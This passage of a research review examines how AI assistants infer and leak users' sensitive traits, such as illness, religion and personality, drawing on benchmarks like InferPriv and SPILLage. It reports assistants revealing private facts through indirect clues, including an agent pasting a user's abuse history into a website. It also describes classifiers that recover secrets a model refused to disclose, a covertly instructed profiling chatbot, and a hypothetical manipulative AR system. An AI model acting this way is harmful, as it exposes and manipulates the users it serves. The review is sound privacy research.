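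The remedy requires people to provide something more sensitive than most of what the system used to predict their age. One user quoted by TechRadar threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. People can also avoid the prediction by verifying their age in advance, but OpenAI does not offer this option to every account.

Still, users can see and challenge this inference. ChatGPT's settings show whether it treats an account as an adult's, and users can prove their age with an identity document. A guess about someone's religion or health would be harder to correct, since few people could prove that they don't have an illness. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how models infer demographic traits from questions, warns that other software may record or act on such guesses. Users would then have a profile they could not inspect, correct or opt out of.

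### What users expect

People need some idea of what a model can infer before they can decide what to tell it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Peddinti and colleagues tested whether their 240 American participants could judge this, using short invented comments from the SynthPAI dataset. Each comment revealed one of eight attributes, and participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight. They picked out the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from random answers, since two of the five possible ratings counted as a yes.

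Participants did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Each person judged four comments. About 8% identified the revealed attribute in all four, compared with 2.6% expected from guessing, and 14% missed it in all four, compared with 13% expected from guessing. Frequent users of AI models did no better than people who rarely used them.

The researchers then told participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's on the same task. One comment said that, since the writer turned 30, people respected the writer more for "driving them around", and a model had inferred from this that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed the phrase to giving people "rides", which left the clue in place, while ChatGPT removed the reference to driving.

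Most people reworded the comment, which was the least effective approach. Making it vaguer, replacing a detail with something more general or deleting the detail all worked better. One successful rewrite changed "MBA" to "my degree". But a more general term can still reveal a trait. When a privacy tool replaced "my wife" with "a family member", the model still guessed that the writer was married, on the grounds that people with families often are.

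The participants worked on invented comments by strangers, and they knew that each might reveal something. In a real conversation, people know more about themselves but may not be thinking about privacy. They would also have to spot the revealing detail without being told which attribute to hide.

### When users accept an inference

Monteiro and colleagues studied how people react to inferences about themselves. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a tool that extracted facts from their messages and inferred further details about their personality, relationships, goals and other matters. Each person then rated about 12 of these inferences, half of which they chose themselves and half of which the tool selected as especially sensitive. Because the researchers' tool made the inferences, the study does not show what ChatGPT itself had inferred about anyone.

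Participants considered 77% of the 215 inferences accurate and were mostly comfortable with them, giving an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort ratings were lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with an average of 3.2 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising. People seemed to mind most when they could not see how the tool had reached its conclusion.

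Participants did not welcome every accurate inference. They thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were of little use for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Other inferences made participants uncomfortable because they were wrong. In one case, a participant had pasted a job advertisement into a chat, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant.

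The participants were willing to run their chat histories through a research tool, and most used AI models every day, so they were probably more relaxed than the average user. Their comfort still depended greatly on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.8 out of 5 if the AI company used the inference to improve conversations, 2.6 if advertisers used it to target them, and 2.3 if outside services used it to act on their behalf.

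Monteiro and colleagues note that ChatGPT saves summaries of past conversations as memories, and that OpenAI has introduced ads personalized to the context of a conversation. In interviews, participants said they had chosen to deal with the AI company, but not with advertisers or outside services.

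## Can other people learn a user's traits from an assistant's replies?

When an assistant writes to other people on a user's behalf, its messages can reveal an illness, a religion or money trouble without naming it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when five recent models handle routine arrangements. When instructed not to overshare, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the user's private trait, but a second model that read its replies could still guess the trait in about a quarter of cases. A case counted as a leak if any one of five replies gave the trait away, so the rate for a single reply is lower.

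In their main example, a travel coordinator booking a hotel asks what an employee needs. The assistant knows from stored memories that the employee has diabetes, so it asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The reply never mentions diabetes, but the two requests together point to it, so a work contact learns of the illness without the employee's consent. Nobody attacked or tricked the assistant, and the coordinator asked an ordinary question.

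### Tests that look only for outright disclosure

Earlier tests would have missed this leak. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models invented profiles with about 147 facts each and had them write to people such as landlords and loan officers. Another model then listed the facts each message revealed, with instructions to count only facts stated in full and ignore anything implied.

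Models did badly even by this lenient standard. Some messages should have left out certain facts. GPT-5 revealed 25.1% of those facts in at least one message that should have left them out, and the open model Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1%. For example, one message to a bank's loan officer described the applicant's weight loss.

*PrivacyBench* (2025), another test of whether assistants keep secrets, found that they leaked them in up to 26.6% of interactions and that an instruction about privacy lowered this to 5.1%. Such an instruction can appear to solve most of the problem if only outright disclosure is counted.

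### How InferPriv measures a leak

Each case in InferPriv combines three parts:

1. **A person.** There are ten invented people, each with 27 stored memories about their background, hobbies and purchases. The memories include one scheduling conflict and, for some people, a dietary restriction.
2. **A sensitive attribute.** The ten attributes are type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome, gout, Judaism, Islam, financial distress and low income. For each one, the researchers added three records to the person's memories, such as a tax record that lists insulin.
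3. **A task.** Ten incoming messages ask about lodging, transport, meals or a work meeting.

This would give 1,000 cases, but the researchers excluded implausible pairs, such as pregnancy for a man, leaving 950. Each case has only one sensitive attribute, so they can trace a leak to the records that caused it.

A reply should not count as a leak if the task required the information. To find such cases, three models extracted any restriction stated in each memory, such as being unavailable at noon on Friday, and judged whether a reply to each message had to address it. The models agreed on 624 of 660 judgments, and the researchers decided the other 36. This check excluded two of the 100 combinations of attribute and task.

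The model being tested wrote five replies for each case. A separate model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read each reply and made up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes, without a list to choose from. It might name high blood pressure for someone whose memories never mention it, so the researchers also ran a control condition with the same person and task but without the sensitive records. They then subtracted the control result:

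leakage = average over cases of [max Iₖ(yᵢ) − max Iₖ(y⁰ᵢ)], for i = 1 to n

Here y₁ to yₙ are the replies written with the sensitive records in memory, and y⁰₁ to y⁰ₙ are the control replies. Iₖ is 1 if any of the first k guesses names the attribute, and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum means one revealing reply out of n is enough. The main results use five replies and either one or three guesses.

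Suppose the guesser names the attribute at least once in seven of 20 cases when the records are in memory, and in two of the 20 when they aren't. Leakage is then (7 − 2) / 20, or 25%.

Huang and colleagues work through one real case. A coordinator invites an invented employee, Paula Phillips, to a conference and asks whether she needs special accommodations at the hotel. GPT-6.1-Sol's reply mentions a meeting on Friday, her vegetarian diet and a refrigerator for storing insulin. From that reply, the guesser's first guess was diabetes. From the five control replies, it guessed only that she was vegetarian, so this case adds 1 − 0 = 1 to the total.

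### What the five models revealed

Each model was tested with two prompts. The general prompt was to use the memories to personalize the reply and accommodate the user's needs. The privacy prompt added an instruction not to overshare sensitive information and to include only details the recipient needed.

| Model | Named outright, general prompt | Among three guesses, general prompt | Named outright, privacy prompt | First guess, privacy prompt | Among three guesses, privacy prompt |
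|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

The guess columns show leakage after subtracting the control. They include replies that named the attribute outright, since the guesser read those too, so outright disclosure could account for most of the 61.3% for Meta's Muse Spark under the general prompt. For GPT-6.1-Sol under the privacy prompt, all of the 25.2% came from replies that never named the attribute.

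The privacy instruction lowered every rate. Averaged over the five models, outright disclosure fell by 83%, but leakage with three guesses fell by only 40%.

The zero for GPT-6.1-Sol depends on what counts as naming a trait. The researchers searched each reply for words on a short list, which for diabetes included "diabetic" and "T1D" but not "insulin". The lists for Judaism and Islam left out "kosher" and "halal", so a guess such as "keeps kosher" would not count as naming Judaism. These omissions could make leakage look lower than it was. Some of the leaks are also closer to disclosure than to a subtle hint, because someone who writes that they observe Shabbat has largely revealed their religion.

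Under the privacy prompt, 90% to 96% of replies dealt with everything the task required, only slightly fewer than under the general prompt. But this measure covers only requirements such as Paula's Friday meeting, so a reply that left out her refrigerator would still have counted as complete.

### One revealing reply out of five

Counting a case as a leak if any of five replies reveals the fact gives a higher rate than checking only one reply. As Mireshghallah and colleagues explain, if each reply has probability p of revealing a fact, the probability that at least one of n replies reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, the probability for five replies is 41%.

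Ignoring the control, GPT-6.1-Sol's 25.2% could mean a rate per reply of anywhere from about 5%, if one of the five replies in each leaking case was revealing, to about 25%, if all five were. In CIMemories, generating five replies per task instead of one raised GPT-5's violation rate across 40 tasks from 9.6% to 25.1%.

Huang and colleagues chose the stricter count because nobody can take back a disclosure. That count is reasonable for someone who sends an assistant hundreds of messages over years. It is less suitable for predicting what one email will reveal, because a user normally sends only one version.

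*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a more forgiving count, in which a case counted only if at least two of three replies disclosed the secret. If each reply has a 10% chance of disclosing it, that happens 2.8% of the time, so the same model could score 2.8% on this test and 41% on the other.

In each of their 288 invented cases, the secret was a fact that no single conversation contained. In one example, the user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third shows that the code stands for counselling at a particular clinic. A small open model was given ordinary tasks that did not require the secret, but it combined the clues and stated the full fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used. It did so in 22.9% of cases when it could see the complete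 history, and never when it had no history. An assistant can therefore state outright a conclusion about the user that the user never stated.

### More reasoning and less explicit memories

Letting GPT-6.1-Sol reason for longer made it better at avoiding the name of a condition, but only slightly better at avoiding clues to it. Under the general prompt, outright disclosure fell from 18.1% at low reasoning effort to 4.9% at high effort, while leakage on the first guess fell from 42.2% to 35.4%. Under the privacy prompt, leakage on the first guess was 24.8% at low effort, 21.0% at medium and 23.9% at high, with no clear trend.

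Removing the name of the condition from memory did not help much either. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of storing each attribute for GPT-6.1-Sol. A declaration states it, as in "The person has type 1 diabetes." The standard records describe documents and usually name the attribute. The third version removes the name from those records.

| Form of memory | Named outright, general prompt | First guess, general prompt | First guess, privacy prompt |
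|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 16.2% | 30.0% | 14.0% |
| Standard record | 10.3% | 35.8% | 21.0% |
| Record without the name | 2.2% | 30.3% | 20.6% |

The unnamed records leaked nearly as much as the standard ones under the privacy prompt, but this does not show that the model had inferred the disease. Paula's tax record still lists insulin after the researchers remove the diagnosis, so a model could copy that detail into a request for a refrigerator without connecting it to diabetes. The declarations, by contrast, mention no insulin or diet, so the model had to supply the revealing details from its general knowledge. The first guess still gave a leakage rate of 14.0%.

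### Would a real recipient know, and would the user mind?

The guesser was a single model instructed to look for private attributes, and the study had no human recipients, so it is unclear whether people would guess more or less. A coordinator handling dozens of bookings might never wonder why someone wants a refrigerator. But a colleague may know the person and see many of their messages, while the guesser was given only one reply, without the message it answered.

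InferPriv also doesn't penalize wrong guesses. It measures how often the right attribute is among the guesses, which is a form of recall. Someone who asks for low-salt food may have high blood pressure or kidney disease, or may just prefer it, so a recipient also needs to know the precision, the share of guesses that are correct, to decide whether to believe a guess.

The sample is less varied than 950 cases suggest, because everyone with a given attribute has the same three records for it. Collecting 100 recordings from each Beat Saber player creates a similar problem. Still, the leaks were spread across several attributes. Under the general prompt, six of the ten leaked at a rate of at least 20% in half or more of their tasks, for both GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose attributes that affect everyday choices such as food and spending. Facts irrelevant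 to a hotel stay would probably leak less often.

It is unclear whether all these leaks are harmful. Paula needs somewhere cold to keep her insulin, and the coordinator had asked about special accommodations. Many people in her position would ask for a refrigerator and accept that the coordinator might work out why. InferPriv counts the request as unnecessary because it recognizes only needs stated explicitly in a memory, and Paula's need for a refrigerator isn't in any of her records. Both prompts also included an instruction to accommodate the user's needs, which encourages such requests. The 25.2% is therefore better evidence that replies contain revealing clues than that a quarter of cases harmed the user.

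Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a test of assistants shared by several coworkers. Someone scheduling a meeting may need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment. Marta's manager likewise needs to know that she will miss Thursday's meeting, but the message can leave out her neurology appointment.

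When a user's need is itself revealing, Huang and colleagues propose that the assistant explain the risk and ask for approval before sending the draft. The explanation matters because Wang and Feamster's survey suggests that a user who sees only the draft may approve it without noticing what it reveals.

### Patterns that a reader would not notice

A reply can also depend on private information in ways that are hard to see. Suppose a model has instructions to keep the number 47 secret, and someone asks it for random two-digit numbers. If 47 never comes up, its absence is a clue that it is the secret. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, trained programs to detect such patterns. With the most revealing prompts, these programs recovered all the two-digit secrets in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both models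 refused to give the secret when asked directly.

More forceful instructions to keep a number private could make it easier to recover. With Claude Opus 4.6, a program recovered 5% of digits when the instruction was a single line and 64% when it was a long formal policy. Random guessing would recover 10%. The researchers think this happens because the model avoids the secret number more consistently when the instruction is more emphatic. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano hardly avoided the number and revealed very little.

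An experiment with user memories is closer to the hotel case. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of memories from one CIMemories profile and had it write routine messages. They then trained a classifier to detect from a message whether the model had been given a particular memory. The classifier detected 63.8% of the memories that were present and wrongly flagged about 32% of those that were absent, a difference of 31.9 percentage points. A model that looked only for outright statements of a memory detected 8.2% and wrongly flagged 2.4%, a difference of 5.8 points. When the researchers adjusted the classifier to have the same rate of wrong flags as that model, it detected 14.0%.

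This comparison doesn't show how much of the leakage an attentive person would miss. The classifier may have used hints that such a person would also notice, such as a request for a refrigerator, but that the other model ignored. In one example, the classifier detected from an email about productivity at work that the memories mentioned two books on adoption, which the email never discussed. But one success is weak evidence, because at its standard setting the classifier also reports about a third of absent memories as present.

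The experiment also covered only one profile and one model. To use the method, an observer would need to know which model wrote the message and generate many training examples with that model. A hotel coordinator is unlikely to do that, but an organization that receives many messages from the same model might.

### Searches, clicks and filters

Some assistants act as web agents, which operate websites for the user. The website receives every search, click and filter. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) had agents shop on Amazon and eBay for invented people whose requests mixed relevant and irrelevant details. For example, a person who needs glucose test strips might also mention a divorce. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by choosing a product category for single mothers.

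The researchers ran 180 tasks with two agent programs and three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs. They report that agents revealed irrelevant details about five times as often through actions as through typed text. That ratio comes from GPT-4o on Amazon with the Browser-Use agent program, which produced 905 explicit cases through actions and 182 through text. With implied details included, the totals were 950 and 507, a ratio of less than two to one. On eBay, the same program revealed more through text than through actions.

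Many of these details, such as a preference for Bluetooth or sleek packaging, were also not very sensitive. In a comparison of search queries, the models generally left out irrelevant health information. The model that counted the leaks could see which details were irrelevant and also the agent's next goal, which a website cannot see. SPILLage therefore shows that irrelevant details influence what agents do. It does not test whether a website could infer those details, whereas InferPriv tests what recipients can infer.

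In a small trial with 13 invented people, telling an agent to avoid irrelevant information raised the rate of oversharing from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started improved task success by up to 17.9 percentage points.

GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini are now old models. Roh and colleagues also tried ten shopping requests on three commercial agents, and the results varied widely. They found no irrelevant details in what ChatGPT Atlas and Brave's AI browser shared with websites. But when asked to find a therapist, Perplexity's Comet pasted an entire forwarded email, including the sender's history of childhood abuse, into a website's search box.

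## What does the headset evidence show about conversation with AI models?

The headset studies give some reason to think that AI models can infer private facts from conversation and that users will not expect this. They provide no basis for estimating how often the models would be right. Direct tests on text are better evidence, and a 2013 study that predicted people's traits from their Facebook likes is a closer precedent than any headset study.

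### The argument by analogy

In *Truth in Motion*, Nair and colleagues write that the way people move expresses their individuality as much as the way they speak. They were warning that the makers of virtual reality platforms had wrongly assumed motion data was harmless. The same comparison can support a conclusion about speech:

1. Motion and gaze streams look harmless, but they reveal who people are and some private facts about them.
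2. They do so because people's behaviour correlates with their traits, and a learning system can combine many weak cues.
3. Conversation is behaviour of this kind.
4. Deployed assistants can combine the cues in a conversation.
5. Deployed assistants can therefore infer sensitive attributes from conversation.

Direct tests support the conclusion for at least some attributes, but they don't make this argument for it a good one. Some of its premises are much weaker than others.

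### How much do the streams reveal?

*Truth in Motion* reports that mental and physical disabilities "could clearly be discerned" from the movements of Beat Saber players. That claim is too strong, because in the fullest version of the results the model was right about only 62% or 63% of people, compared with about 50% for guessing. The headset evidence is good for identity, age and body size, but poor for the health conditions that make the argument worrying.

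A defender of the argument could reply that it needs only some private facts, and that better data may reveal others. In *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Wen and Miller (2025) trained models to detect confusion, hesitation and readiness in people making decisions in virtual reality, and the models did about as well as human observers. But these are passing states rather than lasting traits, and matching human observers is impressive only if the observers are good at the task.

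Research on other wearable devices suggests that richer data helps more with some facts than with others. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) presents a model called SensorFM, whose estimates of people's ages correlated at 0.92 with their real ages. The model was much less informative about persistent stress. Given one person with it and one without, SensorFM correctly picked the person with it 71% of the time, compared with 68% for a prediction from demographic facts alone. Combining SensorFM with demographic facts raised the figure to 72%.

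Demographic facts predicted the Framingham score, a standard estimate of heart disease risk, better than the sensor data did, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.67. This is unsurprising because doctors calculate the score partly from age and sex. A model that seems to detect poor health could therefore be detecting mostly age.

### Combining weak cues

The idea that many weak cues add up to a strong one has a simple mathematical basis. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. An observer who notices a cue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is among people with the trait than among people without it:

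new odds = old odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

Suppose that 1% of people have some condition, so the odds that a person has it are 1 to 99. An observer notices that someone has ten habits, each twice as common among people with the condition than among people without it. One habit raises the probability only from 1% to 2%. If the habits are independent within each group, all ten together multiply the odds by 1,024, and the probability rises to 91%.

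Real habits are rarely independent. If the ten habits always occur together because each is a sign of being over 50, the observer learns no more from all ten than from one, and the probability stays at 2%. This applies to words as well as movements. If someone mentions grandchildren, a pension and a bus pass, all three are cues to their age, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence for an illness that older people tend to have.

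A bigger problem with this step is that the most impressive headset results are about identification, which can use any habit a person repeats, even one nobody else has. Attribute inference needs habits that people with the trait share and other people mostly lack. If Marta always finishes a sword stroke with an odd twist of the wrist, the twist could help to identify her among 55,541 players. It would reveal nothing about Parkinson's disease unless other people with the disease did the same. The 94% accuracy in the Beat Saber study therefore shows mainly that each person moves consistently and differently from other people.

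Identifying someone can still reveal private facts through linked accounts. But this requires someone to have stated those facts somewhere, so it supports a different conclusion than the argument's.

### Words are chosen

A person who wants to hide an illness can avoid mentioning it to an AI model, but a headset wearer cannot change the length of their arms. Words also vary more than bodies do. Marta's reach is the same in every game, but her questions about a tax form may share hardly any words with her questions about a birthday poem.

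Zhu and colleagues asked models to predict from interviews how people had answered individual statements on a personality questionnaire, such as whether they tend to find fault with others. The models had difficulty when the interviewee had said nothing relevant to the statement, and people rarely criticize others in an interview unless prompted.

However, people can choose their words without knowing what those words reveal. Participants in Wang and Feamster's survey did barely better than chance at judging which trait a comment gave away. The review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* uses the term "behavioural residue" for traces that people leave unintentionally, including language patterns and smartphone data.

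Text also differs from motion because people often state private facts outright. This makes the observer's task easier but weakens the analogy between the two, since an observer can score well on text just by reading the stated facts.

### The Facebook likes study

The best reply to the objection that people choose their words comes from research on Facebook likes, which people also choose. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their profiles through a Facebook app. Users could "like" a page to show approval of a band, film, slogan or almost anything else. The average volunteer had 170 likes.

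The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 pages, marking 1 if the person had liked the page and 0 if not. They used singular value decomposition to replace each person's row with at most 100 numbers, each summarizing a set of pages that the same people tended to like. They then fitted a formula that predicted each trait from those numbers. To test the formula, they split the volunteers into ten parts and tested it on each part after fitting it on the other nine.

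| Groups | Pairs ranked correctly (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| African American and white | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Lesbian and straight women | 75% |
| Parents separated before the person was 21, and parents together | 60% |

The 88% means that if someone picked one gay man and one straight man at random, the model would give the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. It does not mean that the model correctly classified 88% of men.

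Picking out gay men from the whole group is much harder, because only 4.3% of the men were gay according to their profiles. Suppose an observer sets the threshold low enough to catch half of the gay men. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the observer would correctly flag about 22 of every 1,000 men and wrongly flag about 46. About two-thirds of the men flagged as gay would therefore be straight.

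Even so, the study answers the objection about choice. Fewer than 5% of the users classed as gay had liked explicitly gay pages, such as one supporting gay marriage. The model relied instead on popular pages like Britney Spears's, which were only moderately informative. Kosinski and colleagues point out that avoiding explicitly gay pages would not have protected these users.

Likes resemble conversation more than motion does because they have meaning. A person who likes a page about Barack Obama has nearly stated a political preference. The volunteers' likes also came from everyday life, not from a laboratory task.

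But the study is better evidence of what a company could do by training a classifier on its users' chats than of what an assistant could infer from them without that training. One of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking a page about curly fries, which nobody would guess from general knowledge. The researchers found this pattern among particular Facebook users at a particular time, and could find it only because many of those users had taken an intelligence test.

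In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Kosinski said he believed the results applied to a wider range of online behaviour. That was also an argument by analogy, but later research supports it. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans. The predictions correlated with actual income at up to 0.43. Adding this data to demographic facts explained a further 6% to 16% of the variation in income, so the model had detected more than age or sex.

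*Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis of social media studies that found moderate correlations for personality, ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

### Trained classifiers and general knowledge

A headset classifier is trained on data from people labelled with a particular trait, and it can predict only that trait. A language model needs no labelled examples because it draws on associations in its general training data, so anyone can use the same model to infer religion, debt or diabetes without first surveying a thousand users. But nobody has fitted its predictions to the people in question, which may be one reason they so often follow stereotypes.

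This difference matters more because general-purpose models have done badly at interpreting motion data. *SensingAgents* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of ten people with smartphones strapped to their bodies or in their pockets. The task was to identify which of seven activities, such as walking, sitting or cycling, a person was doing in a two-second stretch. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model in their own system.

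| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One language model, given the original numbers | 30.2% |
| One language model, given simplified data and statistics | 50.5% |
| Several language models that wrote their own analysis code | 61.3% |
| Several language models with ready-made tools for analysing signals | 79.5% |
| Classifier trained on one person, tested on the same person | 98.4% |
| Classifier trained on one person, tested on nine others | 70.1% |

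The language models seem to do better than the trained classifier on new people, but that classifier was trained on data from only one person, so the comparison overstates their advantage. Most of the improvement over the 30.2% came from tools and methods that the researchers supplied, such as a program that counts steps. Recognizing that someone is cycling is also much easier than inferring a private trait from how they cycle.

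Two studies of earlier models had similar results. *SensorLM* (2025) reports that general language models did little better than guessing at recognizing activities from wearable sensors, while a model trained on sensor data did well. In *Multimodal Behavioral Patterns Analysis with Eye-Tracking and LLM-Based Reasoning* (2025), Guo, Abdrabou and colleagues asked three models to sort 12 programming questions into easy, medium and hard, using eye-tracking data from 19 programmers. Two scored 33% and 32%, about the same as guessing, and the third, GPT-4o, gave no usable answer. When the researchers split the data into rows and columns and had the models analyse it in stages, the best score was 50%, or six of the 12 questions. Guessing would do at least that well about 18% of the time.

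Newer models write much better code and may do better on all these tasks. But the results explain why the accuracies from the headset studies do not apply to assistants. Those studies depended on classifiers trained for the purpose, while an assistant's ability to infer things about people comes from its knowledge of language and the world.

Voice lies somewhere between movement and text. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) played 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures, to 13 models that accept sound, without training any of them to profile speakers. The nine models they class as open identified the speaker's gender correctly 93% of the time on average. They averaged only 26% on income, although the best reached 61%. The highest score for health was 49.6%, which would be no better than guessing if there were two equally common answers.

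Wang and colleagues also tested models on transcripts alone to check whether the speakers' words revealed their traits. Accuracy fell below random guessing. A score that low suggests that the models often gave no usable answer, so it does not prove that the words contained no information. The sound of a recording can also reveal details of the room and the microphone. If wealthier speakers lecture in better-equipped halls, a model might estimate income from the hall, much as a model of headset motion might estimate it from the player's equipment.

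### Questions and months of conversation

An assistant has two advantages that a passive recording lacks. It can ask questions, and it can meet the same person again and again.

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* shows how much the chatbot's questions matter. The researchers randomly assigned 566 Americans to chat with one of three versions of a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 messages each, without telling them that the study was about personality. GPT-4 then estimated five personality traits from each transcript, and the researchers compared the estimates with questionnaire results.

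| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Draw out the user's personality without revealing it | 0.44 | 20% |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 5% |
| Act as a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 1% |

With ordinary instructions, the chatbot inferred almost nothing about participants' personalities, far less than other researchers' models had inferred from social media. With secret instructions to investigate, it did slightly better than those models. Participants found the investigating chatbot just as natural and pleasant as the one that was getting to know them, so they would have had little reason to be suspicious.

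The escape-room game in the headset research, whose puzzles secretly measured the players, is a close parallel to conversation with a chatbot. *Truth in Motion*, by Nair and colleagues, compares the game to the online quizzes that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used to collect personal data. The game's similarity to a chatbot is more useful than comparing accuracy rates because it concerns how an observer gets information rather than how much a particular data stream contains.

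A long conversation history helps for a different reason: conversation keeps moving to new subjects. In the Beat Saber study, by contrast, accuracy barely improved after 100 seconds, presumably because the first 100 seconds already contained most of what a player's movements could reveal. Suppose 2% of Marta's conversations contain a strong clue to her illness. An observer who reads one will probably find nothing, but an observer who reads 100 has an 87% chance of finding at least one clue.

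How long an observer could keep reading depends partly on how long companies keep the data. Mireshghallah and Li compared the policies in force in autumn 2025. Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months by default. Anthropic had just extended its limit from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out of having their chats used for training. At Anthropic, giving an answer a thumbs up or down could extend the period to as long as ten years, even for users who had opted out.

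### Is the analogy still needed?

The headset analogy is no longer needed to show that private traits can be inferred from text. GPT-4 matched 85% of the personal facts that human readers had found in Reddit comments, and other tests have used real ChatGPT histories. Those tests have serious faults, but someone who doubts them should not find headset studies more convincing, because even a flawed test on conversations is closer to the question than a good test on sword strokes recorded by a headset.

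The headset results cannot fill the gaps in the tests on text, because an accuracy rate depends on the data, the number of candidates, the mix of people and the model's training. No adjustment would convert the 94% accuracy in identifying Beat Saber players into the probability that an assistant will correctly guess someone's religion.

The headset research does offer a history of mistakes. For years, companies sent players' motion data to other players because they assumed it was useful only for drawing avatars, so it is reasonable to doubt anyone's intuition about which data is safe. The researchers who challenged that assumption also made errors. They counted a hundred recordings of one player almost as if they were a hundred people, and they could not tell whether a model had inferred income or only age. Research on conversations could repeat these errors by counting many messages from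 one user almost as if they came from many people. The topic of conversation could also confound the results, as the headset can in motion studies.

### One system with both kinds of data

Louis Rosenberg, who co-wrote *Truth in Motion*, expects people to wear glasses that display virtual objects and contain an AI model able to see, hear and talk. In *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), he argues that such a system could use the glasses' sensors to make its conversation more persuasive.

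His central comparison is with a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. The system similarly tries something, measures the person's reaction, adjusts and repeats. In his example, a car company pays to influence a man in a café. The man's glasses show him a simulated couple at the next table, chatting about their new car. When his eyes or expression show interest in the engine, the couple talk more about performance. When his attention fades, they change the subject.

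Rosenberg also lists ways such a conversation would be unequal. The model may have data on the user's age, politics and past reactions, while the user knows nothing about the model. It can analyze the user's face and voice, but the expressions it shows are invented. It would also have more information and training in persuasion than the user, and he expects people to defer to it as they do to experts.

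This argument is hypothetical, not an experiment, and its weakest point is the measurement. Jarin and colleagues found little sign that gaze revealed stress. A feedback loop can still work with a poor sensor if it takes many readings. If each reading of the man's interest is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 25 readings will be right about 85% of the time. Repetition does not help if the errors have a common cause. If his pupils widen because the café is dark, every reading will mistake this for interest, and the system will keep talking about the engine even though he is bored.

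The loop also works without glasses, since a text-only assistant can try an argument, read the reply and try another. Gaze and facial expression would add reactions that people do not put into words and would find harder to hold back. Rosenberg would ban systems that use such real-time loops to persuade more effectively. He also proposes that companies keep no records of what wearers do, that they tell users whenever they monitor emotions, and that virtual advertisements look different from real objects.

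Abdrabou, Ozdel and colleagues (2025), in *From Gaze to Data*, make the broader point that combining gaze with text, images or conversation can fill gaps in each. A conversation can show what someone was reading when their eyes stopped for two seconds, and gaze data can show which part of an answer they reread. An assistant with both could notice that Marta asked about travel insurance and then kept returning to the paragraph on existing illnesses.

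Researchers are already building models that interpret gaze in context. *Gaze-to-text Generation* (2026) describes one that takes an image and a written record of where a person looked, and outputs a description of what the person was trying to do, such as find a red car on the right. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples was not enough to make it work well. This again suggests that general-purpose models do not learn this skill easily, although companies can train them for it.

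Ordinary users already combine other bodily data with AI conversations. *AskWearables* (2026) reports that people increasingly ask AI assistants about their own sleep, heart rate and exercise. The assistant either receives an exported record or uses a tool to fetch the data that the user's account allows. Once the data reaches the model, it is on the provider's systems and outside the user's control. The assistant has both the conversation and the sensor data, so for these users it no longer matters whether one resembles the other.

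### Biometric data, text and inferences in law

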